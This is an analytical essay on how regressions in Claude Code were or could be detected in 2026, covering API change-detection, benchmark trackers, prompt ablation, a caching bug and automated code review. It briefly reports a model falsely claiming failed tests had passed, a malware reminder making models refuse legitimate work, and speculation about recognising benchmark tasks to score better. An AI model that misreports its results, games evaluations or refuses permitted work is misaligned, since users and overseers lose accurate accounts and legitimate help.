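Researchers outside the AI companies have developed cheaper ways to detect whether a hosted model has changed. These methods compare the model's current behavior with its earlier behavior, without trying to measure its quality.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect changes in a model by sending it the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. They repeat the request, average the log probabilities, and test whether two batches differ by more than chance. In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of further training. They then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models, every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. At the API prices they assumed,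 a year of hourly checks cost 14 cents per endpoint.

Many companies do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. It involves searching for prompts where the model gives two possible first tokens almost equal probability. At very low temperature, a tiny change in the model can then visibly shift the mix of replies. The paper demonstrates the method on 131 endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

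Neither method would have found the Claude Code regressions by sending test prompts to Anthropic's API, because those prompts do not pass through the harness.

*You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of texts collected at different times, using a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Applied to Claude Code's replies before and after 16 April, such a test would probably have detected one of the changes, the new word limits, because they directly affect length. But Anthropic already knew it had made replies shorter, and the test would not have revealed any harm to the code.

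### Daily trackers of Claude Code

Some outsiders test Claude Code as a whole. The best-known series comes from MarginLab, a company with no ties to the model developers. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a daily run of 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, directly in Claude Code. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab always uses the latest release. Testing the public build directly avoids the harness problem, and a change to that build can reach the tracker on the day it ships.

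The tracker's main weakness is its small daily sample. MarginLab publishes how much the success rate must change to be statistically significant: about 13.8 points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for a month's 1,400. Even a true fall as large as the threshold would be missed about half the time, because chance can push the measured fall below it. A week of tests would detect a true fall of 3 points roughly one time in four, and a full month would detect it about 70% of the time. The brevity instruction lasted four days, which gave the tracker about 200 tasks.

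On 6 April, StanAngeloff noted that the tracker's status was "Nominal", although the medium default and the thinking bug were both live that day. That status is consistent with either no loss or a loss of several points. The tracker could not have detected the thinking bug at any sample size unless one of its tasks had sat idle for an hour and then resumed. The default's effect on the results depends on which kind of account MarginLab used and whether it set the effort level itself.

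Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* presents another daily SWE-Bench-Pro series, which ended around June 2026. Claude Code solved about 54% of tasks with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7. Brown, who sells access to AI models from several companies, reports a fall to about 52% in the final week but no alarm in March or April. If the series began in March, its Opus 4.6 baseline may come from weeks when the default effort level was already lower, which would make a decline hard to detect. Brown credits the 11-point rise to the new model, but the default effort level rose at the same time, from medium to xhigh for many subscribers, and may have contributed if the tracker used the default.

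No independent tracker is known to have flagged either month. Some newer trackers are better suited to detecting slow declines. As of September 2026, AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* page used a Page–Hinkley detector, which adds up small daily departures from the running average and raises an alert when the total passes a limit. A persistent loss can eventually trigger it, even if the loss is too small to stand out on any single day. The site keeps separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use, and the noisier tool-use detector must stay above its limit for three daily runs in a row before raising an alert.

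Sceptics of trackers also object that a company could recognise benchmark tasks and give them full effort. One commenter in StanAngeloff's thread compared this to internet providers that lift speed limits when a customer opens a speed test. Maier (2026) argues in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that public benchmarks can't reveal a change in how hard a model works, because their tasks are published and easy to recognise. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and sample size and fresh sessions already explain why the trackers missed the known regressions.

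### Declines that are not there

Anthropic had good reason to treat complaints cautiously, because users also report declines that have not happened. In a prominent example from the same dispute, a company called BridgeMind announced on 12 April that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", because its score on the company's hallucination benchmark had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude*, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both tests, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one answer.

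Anthropic had fixed the thinking bug two days before that announcement and had not yet shipped the brevity instruction. Genuine and spurious evidence circulated in the same week and reached Anthropic through the same channels. The day before BridgeMind's post, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said Anthropic had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality.

Chance alone regularly produces convincing complaints. Imagine 100,000 users who each give an agent ten tasks a week, with a constant 70% success rate. In any week, about 1,060 of them will see it fail at least seven times. They have good reason to think something has broken, and they are more likely to post about it than users who had a normal week. Even a real improvement can look like a decline. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced a model with a larger one that was better on average, the smaller model still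 did better in 28% of comparisons between single runs of each.

Expectations add to this, because a user who has read that Claude has become lazy will notice shortcuts they would have overlooked a month earlier. One commenter in StanAngeloff's thread wrote that they hadn't noticed any changes. In another comment, after finishing the long analysis of Vanik's logs, the same person wrote that the visible self-corrections it described were something they had "seen happen a lot". The analysis may have helped them recognise a real problem, or it may have changed what they remembered, and we can't tell which from the comment.

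A company has less reason to worry about a wave of complaints if such waves often occur without a regression. Maier notes that complaints followed the releases of both Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 5 in July, and warns that two cycles are "a shape, not a finding". Suppose, for illustration, that one fortnight in ten has a real regression, and that complaints surge in 90% of those fortnights and 40% of the others. Of 100 fortnights, 9 would have a surge with a regression and 36 a surge without one. Only one surge in five would coincide with a regression, so a team that ignored every surge would usually be right.

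More specific evidence raises those odds. Suppose complaints that all describe forgetfulness after a break appear in 60% of fortnights with a regression but only 2% of those without. The chance that a regression caused them rises to about 77%. A reproducible example is better still, because an engineer can repeat the steps and see whether the fault returns. Anthropic said that users who sent such examples, or reported problems through the /feedback command, ultimately made it possible to find and fix the issues.

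Users can also keep their expectations from influencing the test. Claude Code has numbered versions, so a team can run the same tasks on an old and a new version in random order and have someone judge the results without knowing which version produced them. This won't detect a change on Anthropic's servers, because the change would affect both versions. Expectations influence counts taken from logs, like Vanik's, less than they influence memory, if the analyst chooses the measures before looking at the results.

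Another check is to compare complaints from people a change could have affected with complaints from people it could not. People who had chosen high effort themselves should have noticed nothing on 4 March, and people who never resumed old sessions should have noticed nothing on 26 March. Both groups were as likely as anyone else to hear rumors, so if their complaints rose just as much as other users' did, expectation or some other cause would be the better explanation.

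Anthropic could run a version of this test on its existing records. It fixed the thinking bug on 10 April but did not mention the fix in the release notes or explain it publicly until 23 April. For almost two weeks, users who updated received the fix without any reason to expect an improvement. If their reports of forgetfulness fell compared with those of users who had not updated, the drop would be hard to attribute to expectation. Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

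## Tests for every system prompt change

Anthropic added the brevity instruction in April to shorten Claude Opus 4.7's responses. According to its postmortem, writing at length makes the model smarter on hard problems but also uses more output tokens. The company began adapting Claude Code to the new model a few weeks before the release. It tried to reduce length through training, the way the product displays thinking, and the instruction. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, "unless the task requires more detail".

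Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression. Anthropic found the 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only after the release, when it ran a broader set of evals and removed individual lines from the prompt to measure their effects. The company then promised to run a broad suite of evals on each model for every system prompt change.

### A 3% drop on one eval

Anthropic did not name the eval or give a margin of error. It also did not say whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points. If a model solves 70% of tasks, a drop of 3 points leaves 67%, while a relative drop of 3% leaves 67.9%. The difference is larger on a hard eval, where a starting score of 30% would fall to 27% or 29.1%. Sonnet 4.6 received the instruction too, but Anthropic published no result for it.

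The company also didn't report the results of the other evals in the broader set. If their scores stayed level, the instruction did little harm to most work and more to the kind of work that one eval tests. Customers can't tell whether their own work resembles the work that eval tests.

Anthropic has not explained how a limit on words damaged code. One possible explanation is that the model uses the text between tool calls as notes, since that text stays in the history. The system prompt included an instruction to take such notes. Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code in late March, and *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026) lists the 29 components from which the harness assembled the prompt. One was an instruction to write down important information from tool results, because the harness might later clear the originals. Another, for sessions with clearing on, stated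 that the harness would always keep the five most recent results. A model that has to stay under 25 words can't record much from a long test log, and it can't consult the log after the harness has cleared it.

This pairing is only a possible explanation. Anthropic blamed the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes" but didn't name those changes, and the lines about notes may be older than them.

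### What the internal tests covered

The leaked code already contained the same limits of 25 and 100 words, but the harness included them only for Anthropic employees. *Steering Behavior Through Prompts*, a chapter of an online book about the leaked code, reproduces a developer's comment on the instruction. According to the comment, numeric limits reduced output tokens by about 1.2% compared with simply asking the model to "be concise", and employees were to get them first so that Anthropic could measure the effect on quality. That saving is small compared with the loss of quality Anthropic later found. However, the comment doesn't specify a model, and the saving may have been larger for Opus 4.7.

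Staff also had different prompt text around the word limits. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* shows that the customers' version told the model to keep its responses short and to be "extra concise", while the staff version reminded it that it was writing for a person who could not see most of its tool calls or thinking. Staff therefore tried the limits alongside a request for clarity, while customers apparently got them on top of other requests for brevity. A Reddit user still found those other requests in the prompt after Anthropic had removed the limits. If that combination caused the harm, staff could not have discovered it by using their own version.

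The evals may have had the same gap. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, another chapter of the book, describes a variable that lets eval software hold the product's experimental settings constant between tests. The variable works only in staff builds, so any evals that relied on it would have run with the staff prompt unless someone replaced that prompt for the test. Anthropic's explanation is that its first set of evals was too narrow, and both explanations could be true.

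An A/B test compares two randomly chosen groups, and Anthropic's employees are not a random group of users, so the staff-only period was not an A/B test, although the book treats it as a form of one. Anthropic's developers evidently knew the difference, because they had left notes beside two other staff-only instructions that customers should get the text only after an A/B test with outside users. They set no such condition in the comment beside the word limits, and Anthropic does not mention an outside test in its postmortem.

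### Matching text to models

The leaked code also suggests how a remedy for Opus 4.7 reached two older models. Anthropic had written several corrections for the habits of a model codenamed Capybara, such as commenting code too heavily. One correction addressed false claims, such as saying that failed tests had passed. The developers had measured a false-claim rate of 29–30% for Capybara, compared with 16.7% for an earlier model. But the condition for applying these corrections checked only whether the user was an employee, not which model was running.

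The word limits had the same kind of condition. If Anthropic simply removed that condition for the April release, the limits would have reached every model, and they did reach all three that the postmortem names. The code for that release could show whether Anthropic did this.

The guidance in Anthropic's own CLAUDE.md, its immediate remedy, works only if the developer or the Claude session writing the code follows it. The promised tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes could catch cases where they don't. A reviewer who sees one changed line can't easily tell which models will receive it, because the harness builds the prompt from many conditional parts. A tool that printed the finished prompt for every model, before and after the change, would have shown that Sonnet 4.6 was about to get new word limits. Anthropic has said that it built review and audit tools, but not how they work.

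In late May, the Claude Code version that introduced Opus 4.8 made a "lean system prompt" the default for all models except Haiku, Sonnet, and Opus 4.7 and earlier, according to its release notes. This is firmer evidence that prompts were separated by model, since Claude Code was by then using at least two, depending on the model.

### What ablation can find

To ablate a prompt, the tester runs an eval with the full text, deletes a line, and runs the eval again. If the score rises, the line was hurting performance. The usual test of a new line adds it to the old prompt instead, and the two methods can give different results.

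The table gives invented scores for a prompt with two new lines, A and B.

| Prompt | Harm only in combination | Either line does the full harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither line | 70% | 70% |
| Only A | 70% | 67% |
| Only B | 70% | 67% |
| Both lines | 67% | 67% |

In the middle column, the lines do harm only in combination. If two developers work in parallel and each tests one line against the old prompt, both see 70% and both lines pass, but the combined prompt scores 67%. An ablation of the combined prompt reveals the interaction but not which line is at fault, because deleting either one brings the score back to 70%. This fits Anthropic's account, in which the word limits did harm in combination with other changes and Anthropic chose to remove the limits.

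In the right-hand column, either line alone is enough to cause the whole 3-point loss, so the ablation fails. The score stays at 67% whether the tester deletes A or B, because the other line is still there, and both lines look harmless. The tester would find the loss by adding each line separately to the old prompt, or by deleting both at once.

The difference between the two methods has a simple formula. With s for the score of each version, the interaction between the lines is

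I = s(both) − s(only A) − s(only B) + s(neither)

If I is zero, adding a line and removing it give the same estimate of its effect. Here I is −3 points in the middle column and +3 in the right-hand one. A team can miss negative interactions if it measures only additions, or positive ones if it measures only removals.

Claude Code's prompt had many overlapping instructions, which can hide effects from ablation. In the leaked version, the text for customers included instructions to be brief in two separate components. The instruction to use dedicated tools for reading and searching files appeared in both the system prompt and the description of the tool that runs commands. Deleting one copy would have left the other in force, so ablating each copy separately might have wrongly suggested that both were useless or that both were harmless. To avoid this, a tester can delete all the lines on one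 subject together. Testing every pair requires many more tests, because 40 lines form 780 pairs.

Ablation also measures a line's effect only under the conditions of the eval. Customers give the model instructions outside the system prompt, through CLAUDE.md files and skills, which are instructions that Claude loads for particular tasks. An eval without these instructions can't show that a line in Anthropic's prompt contradicts a common kind of customer instruction.

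### The price of a broad suite

A broader suite finds more real losses but also produces more false alarms. Suppose Anthropic removes 40 lines one at a time, runs 10 evals on each removal, and none of the lines has any effect. At the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, about 20 of the 400 comparisons will look significant by chance, about half making a line look harmful and half making it look helpful. A team that acted on every result would unnecessarily rewrite a good part of its prompt.

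A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more data. Dividing the 5% risk among 400 comparisons gives a threshold of 0.0125% for each, and detecting the same loss with the same reliability then takes about 2.8 times as many runs. Repeating only the 20 flagged comparisons with new data requires fewer runs and would leave about one false alarm.

Testing a second model can also help rule out false findings of harm. A harmless line has a 2.5% chance of appearing harmful on a given eval with one model, and about a 0.06% chance of appearing harmful with both models if the tests are independent. Across 400 comparisons, the expected number of false findings falls from 10 to 0.25. Anthropic saw a drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the same eval, which makes its result more credible than a drop in one model would be. Anthropic has not published how many lines and evals it examined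 or how noisy each was, and the size of that added credibility depends on these details.

The same problem affects release rules even without ablation. If Anthropic tested one harmless change on 10 independent evals for one model, it would see at least one significant drop 22% of the time. With four models, it would see one 64% of the time. A strict rule would therefore hold up many good changes, but a team that often dismisses such drops as noise may dismiss a real one. Anthropic has not said what happens when a change does badly on one eval and well on the others.

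Some losses are too small for any reasonable threshold to catch. If ten prompt changes each lowered the score by half a point, the suite would probably miss every one, even though together they would lower it by 5 points. To detect that decline, Anthropic would have to compare the current prompt with one from several months earlier, in addition to comparing each version with the last.

Ablation also takes a lot of computing. Ablating 40 lines means testing 41 versions of the prompt. Detecting a 3-point loss takes about 1,300 tasks per eval, so running 10 evals on every version would take about 533,000 runs for each model. Anthropic is unlikely to do this for every edit. Its promise of evals for every change and "continuing ablations" doesn't require it, since the ablations could be part of a periodic review.

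### The team's account in July

The best public account of how the team works now is *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), the transcript of an interview recorded in early July. Willison asked Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar whether they were completely confident that a change to the system prompt improved Claude Code's output. "We don't have complete confidence," Wu replied, but said the team did a lot to avoid making performance worse.

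Wu described a suite of external evals that the team trusts and a larger suite of internal ones. Both mainly measure capability. The model gets a complete task description and the full codebase, and has to make the right decisions, fix the bugs and pass the tests. Wu called capability the starting point because it is what users most directly want.

The team was also building behavioral evals for habits that annoy users even when the code is good. Wu's examples were Claude telling people it was time to go to sleep, and Claude stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Vanik's stop hook had checked for the second habit in March. The team ranks problems from user feedback and writes an eval for each, starting with the most important. Wu said this was "not 100% coverage".

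Evals built this way work best against repeated mistakes, because a test is written only after someone reports an annoying behavior and it ranks high enough. If a later prompt change brings the behavior back, the test should catch it, but a change that causes a new problem will reach customers first. These evals are still useful because they can catch problems that capability evals miss. A capability eval can give full marks to a session in which the user had to type "yes, please continue" three times.

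Shihipar mentioned a control that was not among the twelve promises, a code owner for the system prompt. Wu confirmed that this person has to approve every pull request that touches it. They did not say whether the arrangement predated April. An owner can keep track of several changes in progress and insist on testing them together, which would address the kind of interaction in the middle column of the table above. But the owner still needs the evals, because they can't tell how much a line will hurt quality just by reading it.

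Wu also said that Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model. This goes further than the April guidance and lets the team change one model's prompt without changing the others. It also adds work, because each prompt needs its own tests and an improvement to one has to be tried again in the rest.

### Removing 80% of the prompt

The largest known change to Claude Code's system prompt since the postmortem removed more than 80% of it for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Shihipar explained the cut on 24 July in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), which reported "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". In the interview, Shihipar said the change also applied to Opus 4.8, and Wu said that older models kept the full prompt. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*,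 Shihipar said the prompts had grown longer as models got better at understanding them, before they began to shrink again.

Shihipar mainly argued that the old prompt constrained the newer models too much. It had told Claude to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, such as in complex code that needed a longer explanation. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code in its comments, naming and style. A rule that helps an older model can therefore hold back a newer one, which is a good reason to run evals for each model separately.

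Anthropic had also read transcripts of its own staff's sessions and found requests with contradictory instructions. Claude might receive one instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and another to add no comments, because instructions came from the system prompt, skills and the user. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think about the conflict first.

Wu gave a related example, in which the prompt had instructed Claude to always verify changes to a user interface. That is good advice perhaps 90% of the time, but it wastes effort when the user only wants one word replaced. The team narrowed the instruction to larger changes, and Wu immediately doubted the new wording too, because it didn't define "large". An average score would hardly reveal such a problem, since the rule does harm in only a small share of tasks and may slow those tasks down without making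 any of them fail.

For both the word limits and the later cut, Anthropic found no loss in its evals, but it did not name the evals or say how small a loss they could detect. There are reasons to trust the later result more. The team had a larger suite by July, and Shihipar said that the new prompt "took a bunch of evals to build". Removing many lines together also keeps duplicates from hiding each other's effects, although several helpful deletions can hide a harmful one. In guidance that Willison quotes, OpenAI similarly reported that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding evals and cut total tokens by 41–66%.

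Coding evals are less likely to detect rare accidents. Shihipar wrote that Anthropic had originally used strong rules to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. If removing a rule caused a serious deletion in one session out of 10,000, an eval with 1,000 tasks would have less than a 10% chance of producing one. Anthropic has not listed the rules it removed, so outsiders can't tell how much this concern applies.

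### Instructions outside the system prompt

The promise covers "every system prompt change to Claude Code", but the model also receives instructions from elsewhere in the harness. The leaked version had about 50 tools, each with a description that often varied with the user's settings. Changes to such text can also do harm. On 1 May, Anthropic announced that it had removed a reminder to check for malware, which the harness had attached to every file the model read. The reminder could cause older models to refuse legitimate work. Ten days later, the company changed the instructions for summarising long conversations. Neither the reminder nor the summarising instructions were necessarily part of the system prompt.

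In the July redesign, Anthropic moved guidance on verification and code review into skills, and guidance on using tools into the tools' own descriptions. If the company applies its promise only to the system prompt, the new tests cover a much smaller part of what the model reads than they would have in April. It may well test the rest too, since an eval of the whole harness includes all of it, but it has not said that it runs the broad suite when a skill or tool description changes.

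### Access to the prompts

Outsiders could check some of this if Anthropic published Claude Code's system prompts. It already publishes the prompts for the Claude website and phone apps on its *System Prompts* page. In the July interview, Willison said that he still had to intercept Claude Code's requests to read its prompt. He asked for an official version, and Wu agreed to write the request down. On 2 September, Willison wrote that Anthropic still did not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic is not known to have published them since.

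In the same post, Willison uses his public archive of the chat prompts, which shows every difference between versions, to find a long new section on song lyrics in the prompt for Fable 5.1. A similar archive for Claude Code would have shown that the word limits were added on 16 April and removed on 20 April, changes missing from the release notes. It would also show whether a line meant for one model had reached another. But the published chat prompts are incomplete. Willison found that Claude was following rules for ending conversations that no longer appeared in the published text, and Claude said they came from separate blocks that depend on the features in use. Claude Code relies even more on such blocks, so a useful archive would need the full text that the harness sends for each model.

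Users can already test the word limits themselves. Anthropic published the exact wording, and Claude Code has an option that adds text to the end of the system prompt, so a team could run its own tasks with and without the limits and measure the difference. This would show whether such limits harm the team's work on a current model. It would not reproduce the April combination exactly, because the rest of the prompt has changed and the added text would be in a different place.

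## Code review and tests for harness changes

The thinking bug of 26 March was in the harness's code, so no test of the system prompt's wording could have caught it. Anthropic responded by improving Code Review, the automated reviewer it runs on nearly all its own code. Over the rest of 2026, the company also came to rely more on Code Review and less on human reviewers.

### One clearing that never stopped

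After an hour without activity, a session's prompt cache has expired, so the next request is expensive anyway. Anthropic wanted to shorten the history at that point. The harness would add the header clear_thinking_20251015 to the request with the setting keep:1, which makes the API drop all thinking except the most recent block. The harness would then resume sending the full thinking.

Once a session had been idle for an hour, the shipped version of the harness added the header to every later request until that process exited.

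The table follows an invented session in which a programmer works on invoicing software. The model's thinking is labeled A in the first turn, B in the second, and so on. Each row shows which thinking the model receives with that request.

| Request | As designed | As shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Why do the invoice tests fail?" | none | none |
| 2. "Fix it" | A | A |
| *Break of 90 minutes* | | |
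| 3. "Add a test for refunds" | B | B |
| 4. "Run all the tests and fix what breaks" | B, C | C |
| 5. "Also update the changelog", typed while the tests run | B, C, D | D |
| 6. The changelog's contents, which the model asked to read | B, C, D, E | E |

Suppose that in B the model worked out that the tests used an old tax rate and the invoice code was right, so it changed the tests. From request 4 on, the shipped code omits that reasoning, so the model may repeat the investigation or change the invoice code to match the old rate.

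The message typed during the test run does more damage because D contains the model's plan for repairing the tests. The new message starts a new turn, the model thinks about the changelog, and the next request drops D before the repairs are finished. Anthropic wrote that Claude would keep working, but "increasingly without memory of why".

Anthropic's phrase "resume sending full reasoning history" could mean that A comes back at request 4. The table is based on the assumption that A stays out, because restoring it would change an early part of the prompt and make the newly stored copy useless.

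### The cost of repeated cache misses

A prompt cache saves work only on the part of a request that matches a stored one from the beginning. The API has to process everything after the first difference again. With the bug, each new turn removed a block of thinking that the previous request had contained, so the history kept changing in the middle. Anthropic confirmed that these requests missed the cache.

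Anthropic did not publish the cost. To illustrate, suppose a session has 100,000 tokens of history, including 20,000 of old thinking, and a token read from the cache costs a tenth as much as one the API has to process. The table gives costs in full-price tokens, excluding the new text in each turn and any charge for storing the prompt.

| | First request after the break | Each later request | Total with 20 later requests |
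|---|---|---|---|
| No clearing | 100,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| One clearing, as designed | 80,000 | 8,000 | 240,000 |
| Bug, last quarter of the prompt misses the cache | 80,000 | 26,000 | 600,000 |
| Bug, whole prompt misses the cache | 80,000 | 80,000 | 1,680,000 |

On these assumptions, the design saves 20,000 tokens when the user returns. If the whole prompt misses the cache, the bug then wastes 72,000 tokens on the next request, and the session costs seven times what Anthropic intended. The user in Cherny's extreme example, with 900,000 tokens of history, could have incurred the cost of resuming the session again with message after message.

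Anthropic wrote that it "believes" these cache misses explain the separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. The misses would certainly use up allowances faster, but they may not account for all the complaints. Anthropic had also tightened limits at peak hours that spring, and it has not published how many sessions the bug affected or how much of each prompt missed the cache.

The cache misses could also have revealed the bug without a code review. Anthropic says it manages cache use carefully. In resumed sessions, the share of tokens read from the cache should have dropped sharply on 26 March, although the drop might have been hard to see in an average over all sessions. The postmortem doesn't mention anyone noticing the drop.

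### The checks that passed

Anthropic said the change passed multiple human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and dogfooding. The company then took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

A unit test checks one small piece of code in isolation. One test could confirm that the harness detects an idle session, and another that the header leaves one block of thinking in place. Both would pass, because each piece worked and the fault was in the state the harness kept from one request to the next.

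An eval or an end-to-end test, which runs the whole program through a task, would have needed a long pause followed by at least two requests to expose the bug. Reviewers could not see the bug's effect from the changed lines in the harness alone, because the bug involved the harness's history management, the API and the model's thinking at once. Staff who used the product missed the bug partly because two unrelated experiments hid it.

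A suitable test would resume a stale session and inspect several requests:

1. Start a session and complete two turns that contain thinking.
2. Move the harness's clock forward by 61 minutes, send a message, and check that the request carries the clearing header.
3. Send three more messages, one of them while a tool is running. Check that none of these requests carries the header and that each includes all the thinking since the break.
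4. Move the clock forward again and check that the harness clears old thinking exactly once more.

The faulty code would have passed a test that stopped after the second step, since the first request after the break was correct. The test needs only a stand-in for the model that returns prepared replies, so it could run in seconds on every change. A stand-in can't show how the real API handles the header, so one run against the API should check that the second request after the break reads most of its tokens from the cache. That check would also expose other bugs that spoil caching.

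Anthropic now also recommends broader kinds of test. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, presents end-to-end, property and differential tests as ways for coding agents to back up their work with evidence. A property test generates many inputs and checks that a rule always holds. Here, the rule could be that a session never sends the clearing header more times than it has had breaks of over an hour. A differential test gives two versions of a program the same input and compares the results. Comparing the harness before and after 26 March would have shown that the new version's requests were missing thinking from after the break.

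Anthropic did not promise to add tests of this kind in any of its twelve promises. But in the July interview with Willison, Shihipar said the team invests in verification so that "any time anything fails we have a test", and that it has an environment where Claude can operate and test Claude Code. So a test for resumed sessions probably exists by now, though Anthropic has not described one.

### The back-test

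During its investigation, Anthropic ran Code Review again on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. When given the repositories needed for complete context, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic responded by adding support for additional repositories.

The response makes sense because Claude Code has its own repository, separate from the large one that holds much of Anthropic's other code. A reviewer that sees only the Claude Code repository can check whether the harness sends a header, but may not be able to see how the API handles it.

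But the back-test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic's engineers already knew which repositories mattered. In daily use, someone has to choose the repositories before anyone knows about a bug, and giving the reviewer all of them would be expensive and could distract it. Anthropic also didn't report how Opus 4.7 did without the extra repositories, so we can't tell how much the added context helped and how much the newer model did. If both models had the same repositories, as Anthropic's wording suggests, context alone was not enough to find the bug, and Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug shipped.

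The number of attempts is also unknown. If each model had a 50% chance of finding the bug on any attempt and tried only once, the newer model would succeed and the older one fail a quarter of the time, even though neither was better.

Anthropic didn't report a false alarm rate either. If one pull request in 1,000 contains a bug this serious, a reviewer that catches every such bug but also raises an equally serious warning on 2% of sound changes will produce about 20 false warnings for each real one, and engineers might well dismiss the real one. A more convincing back-test would mix the faulty pull requests with several hundred harmless ones and run each model on all of them several times.

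### Code Review's design and early figures

Anthropic had launched Code Review for business customers on 9 March, 17 days before the bug shipped, after months of internal use. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a group of agents that look for bugs in a pull request in parallel. The system then checks the suspected bugs to filter out false alarms, ranks the rest by severity, and posts one overview comment plus comments on specific lines. Large changes get more agents. A review took about 20 minutes on average and typically cost customers $15 to $25.

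The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it started using Code Review. The system found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues each, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer responsible said they would not have caught the problem.

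These figures show that Code Review finds many problems that busy colleagues used to overlook. They reveal little about how many it misses, which is the number that matters for the thinking bug. A missed bug produces no comment for an engineer to mark as incorrect. The figures also predate the April promise, so they can't be evidence of the improvement.

Even correct review comments can make code worse. Imbue (2026), an AI company, had models act on Code Review's findings, and some changed more than the finding called for, which caused regressions. In one case, Opus had reworked part of Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, and scored 16 out of 17. Code Review then flagged a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Imbue gave a second model either the full comments, at over 6,000 characters, or summaries of under 1,000, and concluded that more detail encourages models to change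 too much. The share of incorrect findings therefore doesn't measure all the harm an automated reviewer can do.

### Fewer human reviewers

Anthropic said in March that approving a pull request was still a human decision, but its practice changed over the following months. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (June 2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code and Cowork, says the old norm was for humans to review everything. Under the new norm, Claude handles style, bugs and tests, and humans review where expertise matters, such as on legal questions and security-sensitive code.

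In July, Wu told Willison that code owners still manually reviewed every change to the system prompt and the core of Claude Code, but that Claude was increasingly the only reviewer for the "outer layers". The team had worked toward this for more than six months, so the shift had begun by about January, before the thinking bug. The team moved one group of files at a time, and stopped requiring a human reviewer for certain files when Code Review was catching "100% of the issues" in them.

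That rule can only count issues someone has found. Human and automated reviewers both missed the thinking bug, so comparing them would have shown no miss until users complained. Small samples also limit the rule, because a reviewer that has caught all 50 known issues in a set of files could still miss up to about 6% of such issues, at 95% confidence.

Wu also said that after an incident, the team looks at the pull requests that caused it, works out how Code Review could have caught them, and adds them to an eval set. Later versions of the reviewer must not do worse on that set, and the team runs its evals on new models before switching to them. This makes the back-test routine, and a growing set of incidents is much better evidence than one bug. The thinking bug's pull requests would be an obvious entry, since Anthropic had already back-tested Code Review on them.

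If a team adjusts its reviewer until it catches every old incident, the reviewer may still miss new ones. To check for this, the team could set aside the newest incidents and measure how many the reviewer catches before anyone adjusts it. The test set also needs harmless pull requests, because a reviewer that flags every pull request would score well on a set of only faulty ones.

### The October account

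*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 15 October 2026) describes the whole process. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. Before Claude opens a pull request, it runs the tests, and a second agent reads the changes without seeing the first agent's conversation history. The pull request then goes through automated tests, Code Review and a separate security review, and unresolved findings from either review block the change. A classifier then estimates the risk and sets the number of human approvals required at zero, one or two.

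Some parts of the code always need human review. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by the developer paddo, gives billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure automated tests as examples. After approval, the tests run again on the latest version of the code, and Anthropic's staff use the change before customers receive it.

Wang says the team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without an increase in incidents or reverts (changes undone after they have gone into the main code). The team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how much they comment and how long changes wait for reviewers. It uses reverts and incidents as a guardrail, because saving time on review doesn't help if engineers spend that time repairing damage.

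Wang reports that the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that engineers reverted fell by over 40%. This is the best evidence that the process works, but a lower share of reverts doesn't necessarily mean that fewer faults reached users. If the number of merged pull requests exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

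The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall when agents open many small, safe ones, even if the risky ones are as faulty as before. A fault like the thinking bug might not count as a revert, since engineers often fix such faults with a new change. That bug went unfixed for 15 days, during which a count of reverts would not have revealed it. Incident numbers would be more informative, but Anthropic gave only the trend in reverts.

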